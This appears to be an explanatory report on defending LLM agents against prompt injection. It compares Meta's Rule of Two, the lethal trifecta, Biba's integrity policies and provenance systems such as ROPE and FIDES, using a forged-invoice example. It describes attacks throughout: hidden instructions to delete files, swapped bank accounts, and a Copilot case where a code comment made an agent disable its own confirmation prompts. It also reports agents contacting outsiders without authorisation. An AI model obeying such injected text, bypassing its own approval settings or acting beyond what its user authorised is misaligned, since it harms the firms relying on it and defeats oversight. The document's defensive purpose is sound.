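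Databricks, a data company, keeps Meta's wording in its guide to securing agents on its platform, but its general explanation of how the three properties combine ends with the agent sending data out. The guide's worked example, which also covers altering data, is an agent called Social Gauge that reads social media posts and combines them with a retailer's customer records. A hostile post makes the agent fetch financial data it doesn't need and either send it out or alter it inside the company to influence later decisions.

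| Version | Access | Action | Does it catch an assistant that reads outside emails and can delete files but not send data out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison's trifecta | Private data | External communication | No |
| Meta's rule | Sensitive systems or private data | Changing state or external communication | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Sensitive data | External communication | No |
| McKerchar | Sensitive systems | Changing state externally | Yes, if the file store counts as external |
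| *ASTELD* | Private data on the user's device | Communicating with or acting on external services | Yes, if the contracts are on the device and the file store counts as external |
| Databricks | Sensitive systems or private data | Changing state or external communication | Yes |

Readers can't always tell from the name which version a writer means. Databricks' *Agentic AI Security* lists Meta's three conditions, including changing state, under the heading "The Lethal Trifecta", the term Willison's post uses for the narrower test.

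Databricks also relaxes the rule. It agrees that removing one property entirely is the most effective protection, but says most agents need some degree of all three, so it recommends "hardening" each one instead. Social Gauge would have only its user's permissions, a separate model would screen the text it reads, and network rules would limit where it can send data. These measures are sensible, but Social Gauge would still have all three properties, and under Meta's rule it would need a person's approval or a reliable check before acting.

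It isn't clear that screening counts as reliable. In Databricks' own test, it cut the success rate of a few hundred ready-made malicious prompts by more than 90%. But when Nasr and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a filter of the same kind, fixed attacks got past it 26% of the time and automated attacks tailored to it did so 94% of the time.

*Meta's Journey to Safely Unleash Agents at Scale* (Meta, 2026), a later account of how Meta protects its infrastructure from its agents, doesn't mention the Rule of Two. It describes policies based on who is acting, what the action is and how important the affected asset is. An agent may delete a table of made-up test data, but deleting a table of employee records is a high-risk operation. Agents may never create new identities or raise their own security privileges. The policies don't depend on whether the agent has read untrusted text, so they can apply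 equally to a hijacked agent and one that has made a mistake. Meta expects some of these guardrails to fail, and it rehearses recovering data that agents have permission to change or delete.

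## The view that untrusted input and a consequential action are already too much

Meta's rule lets an agent read untrusted input and act unsupervised as long as it has no access to anything sensitive. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes no such exception. It argues that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its developer must make it "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions with negative side effects on the system or its surroundings.

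Untrusted input and a consequential action are therefore enough for harm, even without access to private data. The agent that reads public comments and updates the firm's website fails this test, although it holds no secrets. The principle still covers leaks, because sending data out is itself a consequential action. Willison quoted the principle in the June 2025 post that introduced the trifecta. In his reading, any malicious text taints everything the model produces afterwards, including its tool calls.

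Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that an email assistant should not write to a user's co-workers without review, because a hijacked assistant could ask them to approve a security-sensitive step or to ignore an alert. A developer concerned only with data theft might allow such emails, since nothing would leave the organisation.

### The integrity model of 1977

The idea that unreliable data should not influence important data is much older than language models. K. J. Biba developed it for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Earlier work on military computers had concentrated on disclosure, while Biba addressed sabotage, by which he meant improper changes. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes that many unimportant programs need to read and that logistics programs depend on in a national emergency. Everyone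 should be able to read it but no one should be able to change it, and a single secrecy level can't meet both requirements.

The work on disclosure included a mathematical model of secure computers that Bell and LaPadula (1973) had begun four years earlier in *Secure Computer Systems*. In the confidentiality rules that Biba restated, every program and file has a secrecy level, and information may only move upward. Biba's strict integrity policy added a separate integrity level and reversed the rules for it, so that information may only move downward.

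The table applies both sets of rules to the accounts assistant. The contracts are secret and have high integrity, while anything a stranger can send or receive is public and has low integrity.

| | Confidentiality rules | Strict integrity policy |
|---|---|---|
| A program may read a file if | the file's secrecy is equal to or lower than the program's | the file's integrity is equal to or higher than the program's |
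| A program may change a file if | the file's secrecy is equal to or higher than the program's | the file's integrity is equal to or lower than the program's |
| Read a stranger's email, then delete the contracts | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the contracts, then email them to a stranger | Refused | Allowed |

Under the confidentiality rules, an assistant cleared for secret files may read a public email and then delete the contracts, because nothing secret has moved to a lower level. Even a program with no right to read the contracts could overwrite them. Under the strict integrity policy, an assistant with high integrity may not read the email, and one with low integrity may not change or delete the contracts, so the email can't cause the deletion. But an assistant with low integrity could still read the contracts and send them to a stranger. A system that needs both confidentiality and integrity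 has to enforce both sets of rules.

Biba also proved that the policy holds over any number of steps. Each time a program reads one file and writes another, the integrity level stays the same or falls, so text from a stranger can never reach a high-integrity file. This would stop an attack through an agent's memory. If an assistant read a hostile email and then saved a note, the note would have low integrity, and a high-integrity payment assistant could not read it later.

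Another of Biba's policies, the low-water mark policy, is closer to the wording of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. It lets a program read anything, but the program's integrity level drops to that of the least reliable file it has read. The assistant would lose the right to change the contracts when it opened the first email from outside, much as in the one-way switches that Meta's rule allows. Biba found that this policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lock itself out of files it needed and could recover only by starting afresh, which for an agent means a new session.

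Most agents today work under something more like Biba's ring policy, which limits what a program may change but lets it read anything. The program itself must therefore check what it reads before relying on it. Biba expected program verification to show that it did. Nobody can yet verify this for a language model, which is why the stricter policies are relevant again.

### Six patterns for restricting an agent

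Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six designs for agents with narrower tasks. The designs differ in how much an attacker can still influence the values an agent passes to a tool, such as a recipient or an amount.

- In the *action-selector* pattern, the model turns the user's request into one of a fixed set of tool calls and never sees the results. A supplier's email can't trigger a deletion or a payment, or alter an argument, because the model never reads it. Hostile text that the user has pasted into the request could still influence which of the permitted actions the model selects and how it fills in any blanks.
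- In the *plan-then-execute* pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Hostile text can't add a deletion to a plan that has none, but it can change the arguments the plan leaves open. If the plan is to send today's schedule to the user's boss, a malicious calendar entry can rewrite the message but not redirect it.
- In the *map-reduce* pattern, a separate copy of the model, with no dangerous tools, reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. Software or another model then acts on the combined answers. A malicious document can't trigger any other action or affect other documents, but it can get itself wrongly treated as an invoice.
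- The *dual LLM* pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses one model that has tools but never reads untrusted text and another that reads the text but has no tools. The reading model's answer goes into a labelled slot, and ordinary software inserts it into the tool call without showing it to the first model. The attacker can't choose the tool but can control what is in the slot, such as the address to which the agent sends an email.
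- In the *code-then-execute* pattern, the model writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives, and the program calls the tools and any reading models. Hostile text can't add a step to the program, but it can alter values that pass through it, such as the body of an email. Some versions, including Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also track where each value came from.
- In the *context-minimisation* pattern, the system deletes the user's request from the context window once the model has turned it into, say, a database query. A customer of a car dealer can't then use the wording of the request to make the model offer a huge discount in its reply. The customer still influences the query itself, and the pattern does little against hostile text in the data that comes back.

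All six patterns are better at controlling which tools run than what arguments those tools receive. That is often enough to stop the deletion of the contracts, since an assistant asked to pay invoices has no reason to plan a deletion, but not to stop payment fraud, where the user wants a payment and the attacker only has to change the account number. Even harmless-looking tools can cause damage with the wrong arguments. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a file assistant has committed to using only a search command and a move command, but an injection still makes it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

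Tightening the format of what the reading model passes to the acting model limits what an attacker can do. A yes-or-no answer has no room for an instruction, but a short piece of text might. For programming agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing outside documentation to a bare description of each function, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wondered whether a creative attacker could still fit an order to delete files, with a plausible excuse, into a name that short.

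### The cost of not acting on what a message says

Many useful tasks require acting on what someone else has written. An employee may ask an assistant to send information that someone has requested by email, and a programmer may ask it to fix a bug that a stranger has reported. In both cases the untrusted text determines what the agent should do. Willison called giving up an agent's ability to do arbitrary tasks a realistic trade-off, though not a popular one.

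How much usefulness is lost depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect planning ahead to make an email assistant only slightly less useful in most cases, because untrusted data should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes or in what order. They are more pessimistic about programming agents. The safest design they consider would let the agent see only formal descriptions of outside code, without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

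In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured how separating untrusted input from consequential actions affects a programming agent. They gave an agent 232 real bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, and inserted instructions to create or delete a file. Neither attack involved stealing data. Without a defence, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and carried out 97.0% of the attacks. They then divided the work between a model that could read the reports and a model that could edit code, and allowed no communication from the first to the second. No attacks succeeded, but no bugs were fixed either, because the editing model had no way to learn what was wrong.

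That is the most extreme form of separation, and any agent would fail at a repair it knew nothing about. Less extreme designs also make agents complete far fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.9% of tasks without a defence and 30.9% under CaMeL. Hu and colleagues had reduced the number of CaMeL's retries to save computing time, and they put its original result at about 35%.

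Hu and colleagues' own design lets the reading model send the acting model hints of up to 100 characters, after a detector has screened each one. On the software tasks it fixed 62.5% of bugs, and none of the ready-made attacks succeeded. An attack tailored to the design worked in 11 of the 232 cases, or 4.7%. None of the 11 succeeded again when the researchers reran each five times, which suggests that chance played a part. A small risk like this may be acceptable to a firm that can restore deleted files. But Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, so the design does not meet Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' requirement that harmful actions be impossible.

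### Google's less strict remedy

Google also treats harmful actions as a separate problem but allows more of them to go ahead. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) name two main risks in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*: rogue actions, which are unintended, harmful or policy-violating, and sensitive data disclosure, which is the unauthorised release of private information. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, an online questionnaire for developers, uses the same division.

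The two categories overlap, because attackers often get data out by making an agent do something it shouldn't. Díaz and colleagues use a leak caused by a malicious email as an example of a rogue action. Separating the categories still keeps developers from treating an agent as safe just because it can't leak anything. The rogue action category also covers mistakes that involve no attacker, such as when an agent misunderstands a web form and buys something by accident.

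Díaz and colleagues want a person to confirm critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data or authorising a large payment, before the agent takes them. Ordinary software, which they call a policy engine, intercepts each tool call and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. In their example, it might block any purchase over $500 and ask about those between $100 and $500. Another rule might stop an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves.

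These rules are looser because they depend on how serious an action looks or how suspicious its source is. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would treat an ordinary supplier's email as untrusted even if nobody had reason to suspect it. Under the example spending limit, an injected purchase of $90 goes through without confirmation. Fifty such purchases, totaling $4,500, might also go through unless the policy engine adds up past purchases.

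Díaz and colleagues accept that fixed rules can misjudge context, because sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wanted or may be theft. They therefore add a second layer in which AI models look for signs of attack or predict whether a plan will end badly. They admit that such models can't provide guarantees and are inadequate on their own for critical actions.

Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, called the paper "less strident" than the one on design patterns. He liked the policy engine because users who have to confirm every action soon click "yes" without thinking, but he had trouble seeing the value of the second layer, which can't give guarantees. His criticism is fair where that layer is the only protection against a serious loss. It is weaker for small or reversible actions. The first layer often allows these without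 user confirmation, and stopping most attacks is still useful there.

### Paying a supplier's invoice

Defenders of the stricter view can reply that only consequential actions need protection from the contents of emails. The accounts assistant could still read and summarise every email, sort the invoices and draft replies for an employee to send. The hard case is a task like paying an invoice, where the consequential action depends on the email.

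Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay whatever is due, and the attacker sends an invoice in the packaging supplier's name. The invoice contains the hidden paragraph about deleting the contracts folder and lists the attacker's bank account for payment. With plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading, saving and paying the new invoices. The plan includes no deletion, so the hidden paragraph fails, and the firm loses nothing because the task never required deleting files.

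The false account number is harder to stop, because the plan does include a payment and the details come from the email. The dual LLM pattern doesn't solve this either, because the reading model would extract the attacker's account number and the software would insert it into the payment without the other model seeing it.

To close this gap, the firm can take the important details from a source the attacker can't alter. The reading model would return only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, in a fixed format. Ordinary software would then look up the bank account in the firm's own supplier list, compare the amount with an order an employee placed, check that the goods arrived and make sure nobody has already paid. A forged invoice could at worst make the firm pay its real supplier money it already owed, perhaps a few weeks early.

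Google has built a demonstration agent along similar lines. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, the agent reads customers' return requests. Its developers assumed that someone might manipulate it, so software outside the model verifies its actions.

An email still triggers the payment under this arrangement, which breaks the principle if read literally. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues define consequential actions by their negative side effects, and paying a genuine debt to the right account has almost none. The reply works for routine invoices because the firm already has a reliable record of what it owes and to whom, and the email only indicates which entry to settle.

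The protection works only if the attacker can't change that record. If the assistant can also update the supplier list from emails, an attacker can send a notice of new bank details one week and an invoice the next, and the invoice will pass every check. The firm must therefore treat a change to the list as a consequential action too, even though the change itself moves no money.

Some invoices have no such record. A new supplier isn't on the list yet, and an emergency repair may have no order. In these cases the strict view requires the assistant to stop and let a person decide. Asking that person to click "approve" on the assistant's summary is a weak check, because a summary of a forged invoice will look like any other payment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Phoning a number the firm already had would be a better check, though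 it would leave staff with some of the work the firm wanted the assistant to do.

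## The view that each action should be judged by where its inputs came from

The accounts assistant uses the same tools to pay genuine and forged invoices. Meta's rule treats both sessions alike because it is based on what the agent can do, not what it is doing. Several research groups instead want software to decide whether to allow each tool call by checking whether untrusted text chose the action or supplied its arguments (the values passed to the tool, such as an account number). If such a check works, it could be the "reliable means of validation" that Meta's rule accepts in place of a person.

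### Added actions and altered arguments

An injected email can make an assistant do something the user didn't request, such as delete a folder or make a second payment. It can also change only the account number on a payment the user did request. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, call adding new operations control-flow hijacking. They distinguish it from outcome manipulation, in which the agent runs only the expected operations but the attacker influences the result, for example by getting a shopping agent to buy a counterfeit. *ToolFence* (2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for cases where the attacker chooses an argument passed to a permitted tool.

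*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on a tool's arguments as generally harder to defend against, because a list of permitted tools can't exclude a tool that the task needs.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that an ordinary log may show that an agent fetched a web page and later sent an email, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. The log lacks provenance, a record of where each value or instruction came from.

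### How labels follow a value to a tool call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks provenance in four steps:

1. Software labels each piece of data by its source. The employee's request is trusted, and a stranger's email is untrusted.
2. Anything computed from several values takes the least trusted label among them. Nobody can tell exactly which words influenced a model's output, so the output takes the least trusted label in its context window.
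3. The developer separates consequential tools, such as payment, from tools that only read.
4. Before a consequential call runs, ordinary software checks the label on the decision to make the call and the label on each argument. Under the basic policy, it refuses the call if any of them is untrusted.

On its own, this would stop the assistant from paying anyone once it had opened one outside email. Biba found the same difficulty in his low-water mark policy. FIDES avoids it much as the dual LLM pattern does, by keeping untrusted text in a slot that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading it. The decision to call the tool then stays trusted even if an argument is not. For example, a developer can require a trusted recipient for a message while letting its body draw on a web search.

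When the agent needs to know what the hidden text contains, a separate model without tools answers in a fixed format. FIDES adds that format to the label, so a developer might let a yes-or-no answer, but not a free-text one, influence a payment.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, combines provenance tracking with a program fixed in advance. An email can't add a step to the program, and the system can refuse an altered argument because it records where each value came from.

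### ROPE's rules for trusted values

In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object that earlier systems of this kind treat a source the same way in every task. A user may type a recipient's address in one request and, in the next, tell the agent to find it in an email. ROPE therefore sets its rules separately for each request.

It applies them only to state-changing tools. Ma and colleagues include any tool that sends data out of the agent's context in this category, so the same check covers deletion, payment and data theft. Calls to read-only tools always go through.

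A value is trusted if nobody could have forged its origin and the user has authorised that origin. A cryptographically signed advertisement meets the first condition but not the second. Three origins meet both:

- the user's own request, together with identity details that the platform holds, such as the user's email address
- content from a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated
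- the user's own protected records, such as a log of completed payments

Before any task begins, the developers list every state-changing tool and every argument through which it could do harm, and give each argument a default rule. When a request arrives, a language model called the router adjusts these rules. It reads the request, the list and some facts about the user's account, but no outside content, so instructions injected into an email can't influence it. Ordinary code then enforces the rules as the agent works.

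Most rules require a value to appear in one or more trusted origins. Some fix the exact value, and others allow any value, as with the wording of an email the user asked the agent to write. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a code repository, are refused by default unless the request names the target. If the firm gave its delete tool the same default, the hidden instruction to delete the contracts folder would fail, because the employee never mentioned that folder.

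The matching is strict. Trusted text that mentions notevil.com does not make evil.com acceptable, and every item in a list must pass, so an attacker can't add an extra recipient to a list of genuine ones.

### Checking one payment

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice the packaging supplier emailed that morning. The inbox also contains the attacker's forged invoice, which has the supplier's name but a different account number.

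The router reads the request, names the supplier as a source and allows the account number to come from that supplier's messages. When the assistant opens the inbox, the labelling software marks each email with the sender's verified address. The attacker can copy the supplier's display name but cannot send from its address, so the forged invoice remains untrusted.

If the assistant now tries to pay the attacker's account, the software searches the request and the supplier's verified emails for the account number, finds no match and refuses the call. If the assistant proposes the number in the supplier's real email, the payment goes ahead. No language model judges the emails at this stage, so rewording the forged invoice can't change the decision about a given number.

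A different request could lead to a different rule, and the same number might then pass or fail:

| Where the account number appears | Rule: request only | Rule: request or named source | Rule: request or own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee typed it in the request | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A verified email from the supplier the employee named | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| The firm's log of past payments | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
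| Only a stranger's email | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The check verifies only the sender's address, so a false number passes if the attacker has taken over the supplier's real mailbox. It would also pass if the supplier forwarded the attacker's message in good faith, because the software labels an email by its sender without checking its contents. Requiring the number to match a past payment would stop both attacks, but the assistant could then pay a new supplier only if the employee typed in the number.

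### A formal test that accepts the changed account number

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) defines integrity mathematically, in a way that means an altered payee can be acceptable. The definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The reference agent still reads that text as data, so it pays the amount stated on an invoice.

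Suppose two runs of the real agent receive the same trusted inputs but differ in their actions, or in the order of their actions and trusted inputs. The agent has *relative integrity* if the reference could produce each run's sequence of actions and trusted inputs when given some untrusted text, not necessarily the same text.

In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An injection that changes the payee to Mallory passes the test, because the reference would also pay Mallory if the invoice listed her as the payee. An injection that adds a £1,000 payment to Mallory fails because the reference never pays twice, and one that deletes Bob's email afterwards also fails.

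Paying Mallory may still be unsafe, but Dongol attributes that weakness to the plan, which takes the payee from an email, and expects developers to fix it there. Relative integrity measures what an attacker gains when the agent obeys injected instructions. ROPE's rules also limit the effects of a forged invoice that contains no instructions, which is the protection an accounts department needs.

Dongol applied the definition to simplified models of published attacks and verified the results with the proof-checking program Isabelle/HOL. In one attack, a bill contains an instruction for a banking agent to pay the attacker as well. Taking away the payment tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text restores integrity, but then the agent can't pay the bill. Limiting payments to a list of the user's usual payees lets the agent pay the bill and blocks payments to anyone else, although an injection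 could still make the agent pay a listed company twice.

The proofs also confirm that an agent can be protected against data theft but not against unwanted actions, or the reverse. An agent that can fetch only one fixed web address, with no data attached, leaks nothing, but an injection can still make it fetch that address when its plan doesn't call for it. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot stole data through an image request of a kind that the agent's plan makes anyway, so integrity holds in the model of that attack, but confidentiality fails.

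The same definition works for programs divided between an enclave (a protected area of a computer) and an untrusted host, which may return false values. In every divided program that Dongol proved secure, the protected code either checks a value from the host against data the host can't alter or doesn't use it. Looking up a supplier's account in the firm's own list follows the same principle. The proofs for agents assume that the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, so they don't cover agents that change their plans as they go.

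### Data that the agent has saved

Provenance tracking also has to cover what the agent writes. If the agent updates the firm's supplier list with new bank details from an email, those details will appear to come from the firm's own records when the agent pays from the list in a later session.

FIDES carries the label into storage. Whatever a tool writes takes the least trusted label among the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool reads. The bank details are therefore still untrusted in the later session, and the payment policy blocks them. This works only if the storage system keeps the labels, which an ordinary spreadsheet does not.

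ROPE instead protects the list when the agent writes to it. Any value the agent writes to a field that later checks will trust must pass a rule at least as strict as theirs, unless the platform generated the value. Ma and colleagues prove by induction that the records remain trustworthy after any number of steps, because they start out trustworthy and each permitted write adds only a trustworthy value. The proof assumes that the developers have found every field that the agent can write to and a later check will trust.

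Settings need the same protection because they can control the checks themselves. In an attack on GitHub Copilot that Dongol models, a comment in a source file made the agent turn off its confirmation prompts by editing a settings file, which required no approval. The agent then ran a command that would normally have needed the user's approval.

### Task success and attack success

A defence that refused every call would stop every attack that needs one, so its attack figures mean little without its task figures. Ma and colleagues ran most of their tests on AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks in software development, shopping and daily life that often require an agent to change its plan midway. These are the results for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini:

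| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| ROPE's default rules, without the router | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Only values from the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Any value found in the environment | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| DRIFT, which holds the agent to a predicted plan | 18.3% | 3.2% |

ROPE completed 29.4% of tasks while under attack. CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks even without an attack, which fits its reliance on a plan made in advance. When a program tailored attacks to ROPE, they had little effect, and multi-step attacks never succeeded.

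These results are strong, but no independent researchers have confirmed them, and several people who worked on ROPE also helped create AgentDyn and the adaptive attacks. The four models tested are well behind the best current ones, which are much harder to hijack. The drop in successful attacks would probably be smaller with a newer model, although the guarantee about permitted values doesn't depend on the model.

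The results depend partly on which model acts as the router. The main tests used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. With Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, 5.8% of attacks succeeded because it relaxed more of the default rules. Forbidding any relaxation brought the rate back to zero for every router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks.

Earlier systems did better on AgentDojo, whose tasks are easier to plan. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack there and completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o, or 16% more with OpenAI's o1. In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL also stopped every attack, but completed about 20% fewer tasks than an undefended agent and used about five times as many tokens.

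Chow and colleagues show that a web agent can plan ahead without completing fewer tasks. Their agent, Baya, writes its whole program before it opens the live website, and text on the site can only fill in values or select a branch already in the program. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7% for an agent that chose each step as it went and also had access to the sites' APIs. On a separate security test, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the other agent. Baya was slower, averaging 327 seconds compared with 87. Its design also only prevents a site's text from adding operations to the program, so a seller's hostile text could still lead it to buy a counterfeit product.

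### Harm through permitted calls

Ma and colleagues examined all 51 ready-made attacks that succeeded against ROPE in their tests. In 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel to the user, which involved no tool call. In another 21, the harm was in the content of a permitted action. For example, a user asked the agent to send a summary of an article to a colleague, Alice, and text in the article made the agent send her a phishing link. The recipient passed the check because the user had chosen Alice, and no rule about origins can determine whether the text sent to her is harmful.

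An attacker can also steer the agent towards a value that is trusted but wrong. A hostile email might cause the agent to pay a former supplier whose account number is still in the firm's payment log. The number would pass a rule that accepts account numbers from the firm's own records, even though nobody at the firm asked for the payment.

In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) tested 50 cases of this kind. In one, the user wants a summary sent to a manager, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check on provenance alone let all 50 through. Their system, IntentFlow, also compares each important argument with what the user asked for, and it blocked all 50 without refusing any of 50 legitimate tasks. A check modelled on CaMeL also blocked all 50 but refused 16 of the legitimate tasks, because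 it required the exact value to appear in the request.

The researchers gave IntentFlow a correct description of what each user wanted. A real system would have to work that out from the request, so the perfect score shows only that the comparison works once the intention is known. In a larger test of 200 attacks, IntentFlow let 24 through, and all 24 altered text such as an email's subject or a file's contents.

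AttriGuard, a system by He and colleagues, tests whether outside text caused the agent to make a call. It repeats each step with that text rewritten to weaken any instructions in it. If the proposed call disappears or changes substantially, the outside text probably caused it, and AttriGuard blocks the call. This might catch the payment to the former supplier, which ROPE could miss. AttriGuard stopped every ready-made attack and reduced task success by about 3%, but it relies on a model's behaviour and offers no guarantee. Attacks adapted to it succeeded 6.6% of the time against an agent using Gemini 2.5.

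### Requests that hand the decision to the content

Some requests let outside text decide what the agent does. If a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a shared file, anyone who can edit the file can add an item. An attacker needs no trick, because the user has asked the agent to do whatever is on the list. He et al. explicitly exclude such cases from what AttriGuard is meant to stop, and Chow et al. say Baya can't support them.

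ROPE usually refuses when a sensitive value has no trusted origin. In one test with no attack, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill by following the bill's instructions. The account number appeared only in the downloaded bill, so ROPE refused the payment. Of the 96 legitimate tasks that failed after a ROPE refusal, 83 failed for this reason. If ROPE had accepted the account number from the bill, it would also have accepted one that an attacker had put there.

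How often this matters depends on the kind of work. An earlier analysis that Chow and colleagues cite found no such tasks in WebArena, a widely used set of web tasks. But an accounts department has one whenever a new supplier sends its first invoice, unless an employee checks the account number and types it in.

### The work of labelling

Someone must list which tools change state, which arguments can cause harm and which sources count as trusted. For ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted this list from the tools' descriptions and the researchers reviewed it. Ma and colleagues consider this a limited, one-time task for each set of tools, but any harmful argument left off the list gets no protection.

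Assigning argument roles automatically is risky. When Ameur and colleagues had software infer the roles of 150 arguments in third-party tools, it missed 25.9% of the arguments that determined whom or what a call would affect. IntentFlow would skip its strict check for each missed argument. In their main tests, the researchers declared the roles by hand.

Websites add to the work because many don't document what their functions do. Chow and colleagues had to inspect each test site and build a reliable interface for Baya themselves. On one shopping site, the documentation listed a product's options as optional, but the agent couldn't add clothes to the basket without supplying a size and colour. A firm with a few stable tools could manage this preparation, but it would be hard for someone who installs a new tool every week.

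### Claims that no label can settle

Even complete labels don't show whether a claim is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support their informal argument of May 2026 with a proof about two situations that look identical to the agent. The proof applies to their refund email because the agent has the same evidence whether the approval is real or invented, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It carries out the attack with probability *p* and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*, so making one error less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount.

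The proof doesn't establish that such a pair of situations always exists. Whether one does depends on what the agent can verify, and provenance checks can remove many of these pairs. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own attacks on an email assistant, the most common successful trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user in the email. A system that labels text by its verified sender would still treat that quotation as the attacker's words.

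Labels help less when a trusted person asks for too much. In another experiment, an internal colleague's email thread asked the agent for one thing the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and one the user had not, such as confirming a deal with an outside company. There was no attacker, and both requests came from the same colleague, so the agent could not tell from their origin which one it was allowed to carry out. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said explicitly that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

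## Whether access to sensitive systems covers every harmful change

Tracing every value to its source takes preparation that many developers won't do. To apply Meta's rule, developers answer only three questions about an agent, but the rule's protection against damage depends on which systems they count as "sensitive". If they wrongly leave out an important system, a hijacked agent can damage it even though they believe the agent complies.

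### The exchange over the word "safe"

Meta published the rule on 31 October 2025 with a diagram of three overlapping circles, one for each property. It labelled the area shared by all three "Danger" and each area shared by only two "Safe". One of the "Safe" areas covered agents that process untrusted input and can change state.

In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule two days later because it covered state change, then added an update disagreeing with this part of the diagram. He wrote that the pairing "can still produce harmful results" even without access to anything private or sensitive. He gave no example, and he regretted that an exception for one pair would complicate a simple rule about choosing two.

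According to a copy of the Hacker News thread on frontpage, Mick Ayzenberg, who co-wrote the rule at Meta, replied that [B] covers any system that matters for the user's critical security outcomes, private or not. He gave the example of an agent without [B] that acts only inside a tight sandbox or is isolated from production.

Meta also changed the label on the three pairs from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg called the concern about the old label "100% valid" and said the rule was a minimum bar and did not describe sufficient security. Judging by the comment numbers, he announced the new label shortly before he explained [B].

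The new label reflects the fact that an agent with only two properties can still do harm. Ayzenberg's explanation of [B] goes further, because some agents that seemed to have only two properties now count as having all three. Under it, for example, the cold-store agent has all three and needs supervision. Willison's objection still applies to any harmful change that an agent can make without accessing a sensitive system.

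### The rules compared on 32 kinds of agent

Five yes-or-no properties are enough to compare the trifecta with Meta's rule exactly: untrusted input (*U*), private data (*P*), sensitive systems (*S*), external communication (*E*) and state change (*W*, for "write"). They give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible profiles. The two rules flag an agent as dangerous under these conditions:

- Lethal trifecta: *U* and *P* and *E*
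- Rule of Two: *U* and (*P* or *S*) and (*E* or *W*)

The trifecta doesn't depend on *S* or *W*, so it flags 2 × 2 = 4 profiles. The Rule of Two flags any profile with at least one of *P* and *S* and at least one of *E* and *W*. Each pair can meet that condition in three ways, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 profiles. These include all four that the trifecta flags, so a developer who follows Meta's rule doesn't need to apply Willison's as well.

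Prompt injection can cause damage only when an agent both takes in untrusted input and can change state. Eight of the 32 profiles meet both conditions, and the table shows how each rule treats them. The last column shows the result if a developer takes [B] to mean only private data.

| Private data | Sensitive systems | External communication | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Rule of Two with [B] read as private data |
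|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Yes | No | Yes | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Yes | Yes | No | Allowed | Flagged | Flagged |
| Yes | No | No | Allowed | Flagged | Flagged |
| No | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Flagged | Allowed |
| No | Yes | No | Allowed | Flagged | Allowed |
| No | No | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No | No | No | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
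| **Flagged, out of eight** | | | **2** | **6** | **4** |

The accounts assistant that can delete contracts but has no outbound channel is in the third row. The cold-store agent is in the sixth. Meta's browsing researcher is in the seventh. It fills in forms on arbitrary websites without the user's logins, and Meta's rule allows it to run unsupervised.

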